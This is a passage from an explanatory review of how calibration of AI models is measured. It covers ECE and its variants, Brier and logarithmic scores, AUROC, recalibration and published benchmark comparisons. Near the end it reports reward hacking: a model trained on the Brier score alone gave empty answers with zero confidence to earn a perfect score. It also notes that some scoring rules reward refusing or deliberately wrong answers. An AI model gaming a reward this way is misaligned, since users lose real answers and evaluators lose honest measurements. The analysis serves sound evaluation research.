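For the ten answers at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average squared gap of $0.8 \times 0.2/10 = 0.016$. The subtracted fraction also averages 0.016, so the corrected error of a calibrated model is zero on average. The correction removes the advantage that flat confidence has on a finite test. However, with randomly drawn questions, an honest report and a flat report at the true accuracy both have an expected corrected error of zero, even though only the honest report is informative.

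According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues found in 2022 that equal-count bins give a less biased estimate than equal-width ones, and they proposed ECEsweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. If accuracy falls from one bin to the next, the bins are probably too small and are picking up noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECEsweep for all its calibration figures. Any method with equal-count bins has trouble with stated confidences, because many answers can share the same value. If 42% of answers have the same confidence, the bin boundaries must split the ties, and the result can depend on how the code orders them.

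SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, prevents the jumps in ECE that occur when confidences cross a bin boundary. Suppose 50 wrong answers have confidence 0.499 and 50 right ones have 0.501. With a boundary at 0.5, ECE is 0.499. If the wrong answers move up to 0.501, ECE falls to 0.001, although no confidence changed by more than 0.002. SmoothECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a tiny change in confidence has only a small effect. *ConfidenceBench* reports it next to ordinary ECE for this reason. A newer proposal, rankECE, does not require choosing a number of bins. In tests on four sentiment classifiers for customer reviews, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) found that rankECE approximated the true squared calibration error more robustly than a binned estimate.

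All of these repairs leave ECE's treatment of rare, confident mistakes much as it was. Suppose a model is calibrated at 90% confidence on 999 answers and gives one wrong answer with 99.99% confidence. Its ECE is only about 0.001. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the calibrated size ratio to catch such mistakes:

$$\text{calibrated size ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong answers}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}.$$

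A calibrated model has an expected ratio of 1, and overconfidence on wrong answers raises the ratio. A ratio of 10 means that a calibrated model would need a test ten times as long to produce such errors by chance. In the example, the one confident mistake raises the ratio from about 1 to about 11. The correctness Brier score also barely changes, rising from 0.090 to 0.091.

The ratio can rank models very differently from ECE. Of the four invented models in the worked cases, Model A has a ratio of 1.76 and Model C has 1.25, although A has by far the lower ECE. Some of A's mistakes come at 95% confidence, while all of C's come at 60%. Models B and D both have a perfect ratio of 1.

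Like the logarithmic score, the calibrated size ratio can't handle a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. This is a serious limitation for stated confidences. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be 1 even when the confidences are completely uninformative, so they pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all stated confidence that falls on right answers. This equals ordinary accuracy when every answer gets the same confidence, and exceeds it when right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

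### Replacing every confidence with the same number

An experiment by Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, shows how much a flat forecast can gain on a real model. They used a vision transformer, a popular image classifier, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 images for recalibration and the other 40,000 for testing.

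Their deliberately trivial method, mean replacement, measures the classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 pictures and then gives that number as the confidence of every prediction. The predicted class stays the same, and the other 999 classes share the remaining probability equally. Chidambaram and Ge compared this with temperature scaling and two other standard methods. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from probability to frequency. All figures are multiplied by 100, and the Brier score is the full-distribution version:

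| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | SmoothECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 9.44 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 2.60 | **21.95** | **56.83** |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | 4.03 | 27.17 | infinite |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 24.13 | infinite |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | **0.18** | **0.18** | 27.51 | 144.66 |

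Mean replacement has by far the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Its ECE of 0.18 is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of pictures. Its Brier score also follows from accuracy alone. With 1,000 classes, a constant confidence equal to the accuracy $a$, and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, the Brier score is very close to $1-a^2$, and $1 - 0.8514^2$ is 0.2751. The original classifier's confidences were too low, but its Brier score was 4.8 points better because they still helped to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

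SmoothECE has no jumps at bin boundaries, but it also gives mean replacement a score of 0.18. The same happened with the adaptive error of Nixon and colleagues. A better estimate of calibration error therefore doesn't remove the incentive to give constant confidence, because a constant confidence can be calibrated. The problem is using calibration error alone to choose a model.

Histogram binning, unlike mean replacement, is an established method, but it shows a similar pattern. It cut ECE from 9.42 to 5.06 but raised the Brier score from 22.73 to 27.17. Part of that rise comes from lost accuracy, since the method can change which class has the highest probability. Chidambaram and Ge repeated the experiment with three more ImageNet networks and with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all five repeats, mean replacement had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score, and temperature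 scaling had the best Brier score.

They note that AUROC would also detect mean replacement, since it would fall to 0.5. They still prefer a proper score computed over all the classes, because a classifier that is always wrong can have a correctness Brier score close to zero. They criticise a 2023 study of stated confidence in language models by Tian and colleagues for reporting the correctness Brier score.

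The problem also arises with language models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, but reports ECE anyway because it is a standard baseline. The warning applies to easy exams, such as the medical questions in the *BAS* benchmark, where DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.1% correctly and had an ECE of 0.026. If it had stated 95% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.029.

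*BAS* also reports an experiment much like the ImageNet one. It used isotonic regression to recalibrate the stated confidences of five language models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models mostly got wrong. The models were extremely overconfident, and recalibration cut their ECE from 0.61–0.89 to 0.06 or less.

The paper's own score makes it possible to check how informative the new confidences were. A right answer with confidence $c$ scores $c$, a wrong one scores $c + \ln(1-c)$, and higher is better. A model with accuracy $a$ that always gives confidence $a$ would therefore score $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's accuracy on the benchmark:

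| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS after | BAS of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 0.886 | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.642 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 19.6% | 0.607 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.841 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

After recalibration, every model scores within 0.01 of what a constant confidence would score. If Llama's confidences had separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, it could have scored 0.194. By this measure, the confidences were hardly more useful than telling the user that about one answer in five is right, even though an ECE of 0.015 looks excellent.

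*BAS* correctly presents the recalibration as an improvement. GPT-4o-mini scored −3.86 before recalibration, much worse than the zero it would get for never answering. Its Brier score would improve too. The Brier score is never smaller than the square of ECE, so GPT-4o-mini's correctness Brier score was at least 0.78 before recalibration, and a constant confidence of 8.9% would lower it to about 0.08. Mean replacement worsens the Brier score only when the information in a model's confidences lowers the score by more than their miscalibration raises it. This was true of the ImageNet classifiers, but it is not true of a model as overconfident as GPT-4o-mini.

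### Training methods that lower ECE and blur right and wrong

Mean replacement destroys all the information in the confidences. Some common training methods can destroy part of it. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class, which discourages extreme confidence. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, compared ordinary training with label smoothing and three other methods that penalise or soften confident predictions. These were the results for one network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, again multiplied by 100:

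| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.74 | 4.80 | **90.90** | 10.92 |
| Label smoothing | **94.11** | 3.86 | 75.96 | 10.47 |
| Entropy regularisation | 93.86 | 4.32 | 88.28 | 10.53 |
| Mixup | 93.99 | 3.75 | 84.38 | **9.79** |
| Focal loss | 93.63 | **3.48** | 84.50 | 10.88 |

All four methods lowered ECE, and all four made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Singh and colleagues explain that if a network is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Lowering confidence everywhere then reduces ECE, even if it also narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

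Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing AUROCs across networks because each network makes its own mistakes. But the accuracies in the table differ by less than half a point, so different mistakes are unlikely to explain the 15-point fall in AUROC under label smoothing.

This experiment is also evidence against relying on the Brier score alone, because the score improved for all four methods despite the loss. In Murphy's decomposition, better reliability can outweigh worse resolution, and the full-distribution score also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. With another network, DenseNet-121, label smoothing did worsen the Brier score, from 7.43 to 8.51, while AUROC fell from 92.12 to 73.56 and ECE barely changed (2.80 against 2.83).

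The effect was much weaker on ImageNet, where AUROC fell by between 0.3 and 1.6 points. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the ImageNet network had not memorised its training data. Its training accuracy was about 78%, compared with over 99% on the CIFAR collections. We therefore can't assume the trade-off is the same size in language models, but the results are a good reason to check AUROC whenever a training method is said to improve calibration.

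### Comparing models after recalibration

Miscalibration that a single fitted parameter can remove arguably shouldn't decide which of two models is better. Ashukha and colleagues argue this about the logarithmic score and say that models should be compared only at their best temperatures. In one of their ImageNet experiments, they averaged an ensemble's predictions over several altered copies of each picture. This appeared to worsen the logarithmic score at the default temperature, but improved it after temperature scaling. They note that the Brier score is also sensitive to temperature.

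The temperature has to be fitted on different graded answers from the ones used to score it. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set at random into two halves, fit the temperature on each half and score it on the other, so they score every question without using a temperature fitted to it. They repeat this five times and average the results.

In the earlier test with true chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the timid model reported 0.65 and 0.55, for a Brier score of 0.21. With enough graded answers, a fitted correction would map these confidences to 0.9 and 0.3 and lower the score to 0.15, the same as the honest model's. The flat model would stay at 0.24, because no correction can separate answers that all have the same confidence. Comparing Brier scores after recalibration therefore shows how much information each model's confidences carry about which answers are correct.

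The choice of score for fitting the correction matters. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as choosing the temperature that minimises ECE. On a yes-or-no task where each answer is correct half the time, an infinite temperature turns every probability into 0.5 and makes ECE zero. Fitting the temperature with the logarithmic score or the Brier score avoids rewarding this.

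Temperature scaling is also too weak for some language models. It divides the log-odds of a stated confidence by a positive number, so it can lower 95% towards 50% but never below it. GPT-4o-mini answered 9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so its confidences needed to fall much further. Isotonic regression can lower them that far, and so can Platt scaling, which fits a shift as well as a slope.

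Even with token probabilities, a single temperature may be too crude. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles of fine-tuned language models on text classification. One temperature raises or lowers uncertainty everywhere, so it can't correct an ensemble that is overconfident on unfamiliar texts and underconfident on familiar ones. *JUCAL* added a second parameter that weights disagreement among the models. With it, an ensemble of five could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50 on the logarithmic score. A ranking after recalibration can therefore depend on the method, so a fair comparison has to use the same method and the same amount of fitting data for every model.

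Recalibrated scores are not enough on their own, because most users get the model as it is and have no graded answers with which to correct it. The score before recalibration is the relevant one for them. A correction fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. Reporting both scores serves these users as well as developers, and the difference between them is the calibration loss that Ferrer and Ramos recommend.

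The other objection is that recalibrated scores may add little information beyond accuracy. Across the image classifiers studied by Ashukha and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithmic score was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after. Such a score mostly repeats the accuracy ranking, so it is little help in comparing how well each model's confidence identifies its mistakes.

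## Published comparisons of language models in which the metrics disagree

### Five models and a constant forecast on KalshiBench

When language models take the same exam, each is scored for correctness on its own answers. Forecasting tests remove that difference because every model predicts the same events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a forecasting test built from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. Five models answered the same 300 questions, all of which resolved after October 1, 2025, so that no model could have learned the outcomes in training. Each model had to answer yes or no and state, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the answer was yes.

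| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **69.3%** | 0.120 | **0.227** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| Constant 40% | 59.7% | **0** | 0.241 |

The last row shows the score of a constant forecast that gives every event a probability of about 40%, the share of events that happened. ECE ranks this forecast ahead of all five models, while the Brier score ranks it behind Claude. The Brier ranking is better because Claude's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 68 events to which Claude gave less than 20%, 19% happened. Of the 36 to which it gave 80% or more, 69% happened, so Claude is overconfident at the top of the scale.

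ECE and the Brier score rank the five models in the same order. GPT-5.2, which Nel ran with extended reasoning, comes last on both by a wide margin, and Nel concludes that reasoning harms calibration. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 didn't give the number specified in the prompt, which was the probability of yes. It answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. "No" with 95 would then mean a 5% chance of yes, but the benchmark scored it as a 95% chance.

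Nel's error rates support this explanation. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence. Only about a third of the events in that range happened, so if those answers had all been "yes", about two thirds of them would have been wrong.

The published figures are enough to estimate what GPT-5.2 would have scored if its numbers were confidence in its own answers. Its mean confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy 65.3%, and it seems to have been overconfident at every level, so its ECE would be about 0.15. For the Brier score, expand the squared gap between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ and fill in the averages:

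$$\overline{c^2} - 2\,\overline{cz} + \overline{z} \approx 0.663 - 2(0.535) + 0.653 \approx 0.25.$$

That is far better than 0.433 and close to the constant forecast's score. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show the same confusion to a lesser degree. If every number is read as confidence in the stated answer, all five models score between 0.22 and 0.26. A sample of 300 questions can hardly distinguish scores that close, so the evidence that reasoning harms calibration mostly disappears.

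The agreement between ECE and the Brier score was therefore weak evidence here, because Nel computed both from the same numbers. A strictly proper score such as the Brier score rewards an honest probability for the event it scores, but this guarantee does not apply when the model gives an honest probability for a different event.

### ConfidenceBench and the price of a refusal

In ConfidenceBench, the four-option test of stated confidence from the worked cases, the metrics disagree in ways that don't depend on a misreading. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private questions three times each. The questions cover physical scenes, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

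The Brier score in the table below is the correctness version. The last column shows the repaired loss of Lu and colleagues, which is the Brier score plus the share of wrong answers and can be calculated from the published averages alone. The last row shows the expected scores of a model that refuses every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Correctness Brier | Repaired loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.343 |
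| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.276 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.428 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.404 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.814 |
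| Refusing everything | 25% | near 0 | 0.188 | 0.938 |

The clearest reversal is between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's ECE is better by 0.031 and Opus's Brier score is better by 0.034, and both gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs. Murphy's decomposition attributes about half of Opus's Brier lead to accuracy, since a constant confidence equal to each model's own accuracy would score 0.190 for Opus and 0.207 for Sonnet. The rest comes from the models' confidences, which improve on that constant by 0.041 for Opus and only 0.024 for Sonnet. Opus's confidences are therefore more informative even after subtracting their larger miscalibration, so the Brier score ranks the two models correctly.

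Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score in the table, at 0.103, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Opus the best calibrated based on the unrounded figures. Opus beats its constant by 0.079 and Gemini beats its own by 0.040, so Opus's score is due more to its confidences and Gemini's more to its accuracy. SmoothECE, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini, is better evidence than the unrounded Brier scores that Opus is the better calibrated. Gemini is clearly ahead on the repaired loss.

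GPT-5 Nano has a better correctness Brier score than Claude Opus 4.5 even though it answers fewer questions correctly. Under the repaired loss, Opus 4.5 ranks above Nano. Nano also refused most often, on 18.7% of questions. Most refusals in the benchmark were refusals to quote copyrighted books.

The benchmark scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which still rewards a model for refusing when it is unsure. A model that refused all 200 questions would beat five of the 15 models on the Brier score. One of the five is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answers 69% of the questions correctly and which most users would prefer to a model that never answers. The model that always refused would also beat all 15 on ECE, where its score would differ from a perfect 0 only by sampling noise of about 0.02.

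The benchmark is small, and the spread between runs does not measure how the ranking would change with another 200 questions. The human baseline comes from one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

### Llama 3 in Chinese

The metrics disagree in an unusual way in a comparison across languages, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested eight open models on 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages from MMMLU, a human translation of the MMLU exam. It used the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence. Some of the results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) are below, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy.

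| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23.1 | 41.94 | 50.63 | 19.56 | 17.8 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 8.18 | 58.00 | 19.43 | 19.9 |
| Spanish | 52.0 | 18.21 | 71.65 | 21.89 | 25.0 |
| English | 61.2 | 4.61 | 80.36 | 17.63 | 23.7 |

Chinese has the worst ECE of all 15 languages but the second-best Brier score of the 14 non-English languages. Llama's accuracy in Chinese is below the 25% expected from guessing, and its confidences cluster around that level, with a mean of 23.2%. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues argue that low confidence in mostly wrong answers gives a good Brier score, whereas ECE measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy within each bin.

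The first half of that explanation is right. Accuracy in Chinese is 23.1%, which makes the uncertainty term 0.178, compared with 0.25 in Spanish, so the Brier score starts from a much lower base. Llama's confidences in Chinese make the score worse than a constant would, and they are slightly higher on wrong answers (23.6%) than on right ones (22.2%). In Spanish they improve on the constant by 3.1 points. The correctness Brier score therefore ranks Chinese, where confidence is useless, ahead of Spanish, where it works fairly well. The repaired loss puts Chinese last, at 0.965.

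The second half can't be right. If the confidences cluster around 23% and 23% of the answers are correct, ECE should be small. There is also a hard limit. Gaps inside a bin can cancel but never grow, so ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, which the published averages give as

$$0.231 \times (1 - 0.222) + 0.769 \times 0.236 = 0.361.$$

The reported value is 0.419. Other entries give a Brier score smaller than the square of ECE, which is impossible. For Mistral in Hindi, an ECE of 39.77 requires a Brier score of at least 15.8, but the paper gives 6.23.

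The most likely cause is that the code averaged the bins without weighting them by size. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, and DeepSeek got 1.1% of the Korean ones. When nearly every answer is wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is roughly the bin's midpoint. The midpoints of ten bins average 50%, which is close to the reported ECEs of 49.70 and 49.09. In Chinese, an unweighted average would give a handful of confident answers as much weight as the hundreds with confidence near 23%.

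A properly weighted ECE would probably be below 0.13. Llama's AUROC is about one half, so its resolution should be close to zero, and the 0.018 by which its Brier score exceeds that of the constant prediction is therefore nearly all reliability. ECE can't be larger than the square root of the reliability term, which is about 0.13 here.

In this case, ECE exaggerates the miscalibration because of how it was apparently computed, and the Brier score makes the failure look like a success. Accuracy and AUROC reflect the failure correctly.

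Llama's average confidence is also lower than should be possible. The paper defines confidence as the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1, which can't average less than 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to something other than the four letters. On Belebele, a reading test that the same paper uses, Llama gets 76.5% and 81.2% of the questions right in two versions of Chinese. The model may read Chinese well enough, with the MMMLU set-up failing to pick up its answers.

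Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance. That rule would exclude the Chinese result but not the Yoruba one, where accuracy is just above chance and the Brier score is the best outside English. Their main conclusion is that models' confidence is less reliable outside English. AUROC, which doesn't depend on bins, supports this conclusion. It was higher in English than the average over other languages for all eight models, with Llama scoring 80.4 in English and 64.1 on average in the others.

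### Low ECE from uninformative confidence

The Belebele results contain a real example of uninformative confidence that happens to match accuracy. (The ECEs there are consistent with the Brier scores, unlike those for MMMLU.) Llama 3 answered 400 questions in each language:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 31.8 | **2.4** | 53.1 | 21.7 |
| English | 87.8 | 4.0 | **87.9** | **8.1** |

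Llama has a lower, and so better, ECE in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, than in English. But its Brier score in Oromo is 21.7, the same as a constant confidence of 31.8% would get. By this measure, its confidences are no more informative than knowing that about a third of its answers are right. Llama also has a lower ECE in fourteen other language versions than in English, and it gets fewer than half of the questions right in each of them.

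With 400 questions, a model that gave every answer the same perfectly calibrated confidence would still have an ECE of about 2 points by chance, so 2.4 against 4.0 is little evidence of a real difference. The 35-point difference in AUROC is too large to dismiss as chance. The ECE for Oromo isn't exactly wrong, since a user who knew the confidences would expect about the right number of mistakes.

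Random confidences can score well on ECE. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares six ways of getting a confidence from one model, Qwen3-32B, and includes a random confidence as a baseline. The model classified texts from four datasets, including film reviews and product searches. AUARC in the table is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a user rejects the least confident ones. A higher AUARC is better.

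| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.223 | 0.482 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.296 | 0.573 | 0.683 |
| Token probability of the class | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Stated number | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 |
| Stated number, mean of several samples | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.734 |
| Stated number, best of two guesses | **0.202** | **0.689** | 0.731 |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.234 | 0.670 | **0.736** |

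The random confidence has a better ECE than five of the six real methods, but all six have better AUROC and AUARC than it does. The paper reports no Brier score, so its results don't show whether the information in the real methods' confidences outweighs their miscalibration.

Merdjanovska and colleagues focused mainly on another problem, which is that models state only a few different confidence values. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, Qwen used only eight, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6% of answers would reach an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To get past 98%, they would have to reject 39.7%, because no threshold lies in between.

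Such gaps also distort AUARC. Many researchers join the points of the curve with straight lines, as if accuracy rose steadily between two neighboring thresholds, although users cannot choose a threshold between them. Agreement among samples had the best AUARC of the five established methods with straight lines (0.808), but the worst with steps, which keep accuracy level until the next real threshold (0.683).

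The weighted method in the last row improves the stated numbers by averaging over the digits the model might have written, using their probabilities as weights, instead of taking only the "95" it wrote. This produced at least 630 different values per dataset and reduced the share of film reviews a user must reject for 98% accuracy to 28.1%. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so comparing the methods by ECE alone would not have shown this improvement. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* likewise found on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that good calibration did not necessarily mean good ranking of errors.

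### The same answer with a different confidence

In most comparisons, changing the prompt alters both the answers and the confidences, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, which gave 20 model-dataset combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence. Kim and Kang then measured the token probability of that same answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced it.

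| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated numbers have a higher AUROC than token probabilities after the bare question, but a lower one after the full prompt. The answers and grades are the same in both cases, yet the results disagree about which kind of confidence better separates right from wrong answers. The direction of change was the same in all 20 combinations.

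The average ECE is misleading here because it hardly differs between the two contexts, although the mean token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The models went from underconfident to overconfident and ended up about equally far from their accuracy. In individual combinations, the gap in ECE between stated numbers and token probabilities changed by 0.287 on average. The method with the lower ECE changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only cases in which the confidence intervals supported the ranking in both contexts.

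The dispute about bins concerns a comparatively small effect. Replacing the usual ECE with other estimators changed the same gap by only 0.005 to 0.027. A stricter rule for grading answers changed it by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, across the 15 combinations where that rule made sense. Most papers report their number of bins, but according to Kim and Kang, some don't report where the token probability was read.

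Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. Adding only a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, reversed the average AUROC gap. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and that researchers should measure confidence under the prompt with which they intend to use it. A correction fitted in one context did not carry over to the other, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons made after recalibration.

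Stated confidence is no more stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used seven prompts with the same meaning to ask nine models how confident they were in an answer. The prompts changed the scale, replaced "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", or offered phrases such as "almost certain". GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across the prompts. That example is extreme, but stated confidence was also the most prompt-sensitive kind on average.

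No scoring rule corrects for the effect of the prompt on a model's stated confidence. If two prompts lead a model to state different confidences, the Brier score is a correct measure of each set of forecasts, but the two scores can differ. A paper that compares models on stated confidence therefore evaluates each model only in combination with one prompt.

Xia and colleagues also simulated a case in which all three metrics look good but the confidence scores can't help choose between two answers to the same question. They gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the question's average chance of a right answer. This produced an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. These confidence scores would still be useful for deciding which questions to hand to a human.

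### What developers and researchers report

Anyone comparing current models usually has to rely on studies like these. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in nine developers' reports, including those on Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did document how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration, but later releases dropped the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

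They attribute the lack of calibration scores in those reports to convention. A calibration score needs a confidence and a grade for each answer, and most of the multiple-choice, mathematics and coding benchmarks in those reports already supply the grade. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration scores as a flaw in method.

Adding a single column for either ECE or the correctness Brier score would be an improvement, but the table could still easily mislead. Researchers' own tables often lack metrics too. Those by Nel and by ffrench-Constant and colleagues leave out AUROC, while those by Merdjanovska and colleagues and by Kim and Kang leave out the Brier score. Readers can discover that something is wrong with the Chinese result in Zhou and colleagues' paper only because it reports accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together.

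## What happens when models are trained on these scores

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring many attempts at the same question and making the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If a score rewards behavior its designers didn't want, the model tends to learn that behavior. Using a metric as the reward is therefore a demanding test of that metric.

The correctness Brier score fails this test when it is the whole reward, because a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a perfect score. Training can also move a model towards such answers in small steps. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ falls from one half towards zero. At $p = 0.3$, the expected penalty is 0.21. Improving the answer to $p = 0.4$ raises the penalty to 0.24, while worsening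 it to $p = 0.2$ lowers the penalty to 0.16.

Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer 63% of the questions in HotpotQA correctly, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its accuracy was 0%, and its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

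### Correctness minus the squared error

The remedy in Damani and colleagues' paper is to give one point for a correct answer and subtract the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

This reward is 1 minus the repaired loss of Lu and colleagues, so the two always rank models in the same order. If the answer has chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

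As under that loss, the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting $c = p$, which gives it an expected reward of $p^2$. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance. The expected reward for the first answer is 0.49 if the model reports 70% confidence and 0.40 if it reports 100%. The expected reward for the second is 0.04 if the model reports 20% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0.

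Whether the remedy works depends on how much weight the squared gap gets. If it counts $k$ times, an honest model's expected reward is $p - kp(1-p)$. When $k$ is greater than 1, this falls at first as $p$ rises from zero. With $k = 2$, it is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 0.5, so on a question the model would probably get wrong, a deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

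### Why the logarithmic version fails

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work as a replacement for the squared gap. At equal weight, a right answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$. The expected reward of an honest model and its slope are

$$W(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad W'(p) = 1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The slope is negative until $p = 1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. Up to that point, a better answer lowers the expected reward. The reward then rises, but it stays below zero until $p$ is about 0.65:

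| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

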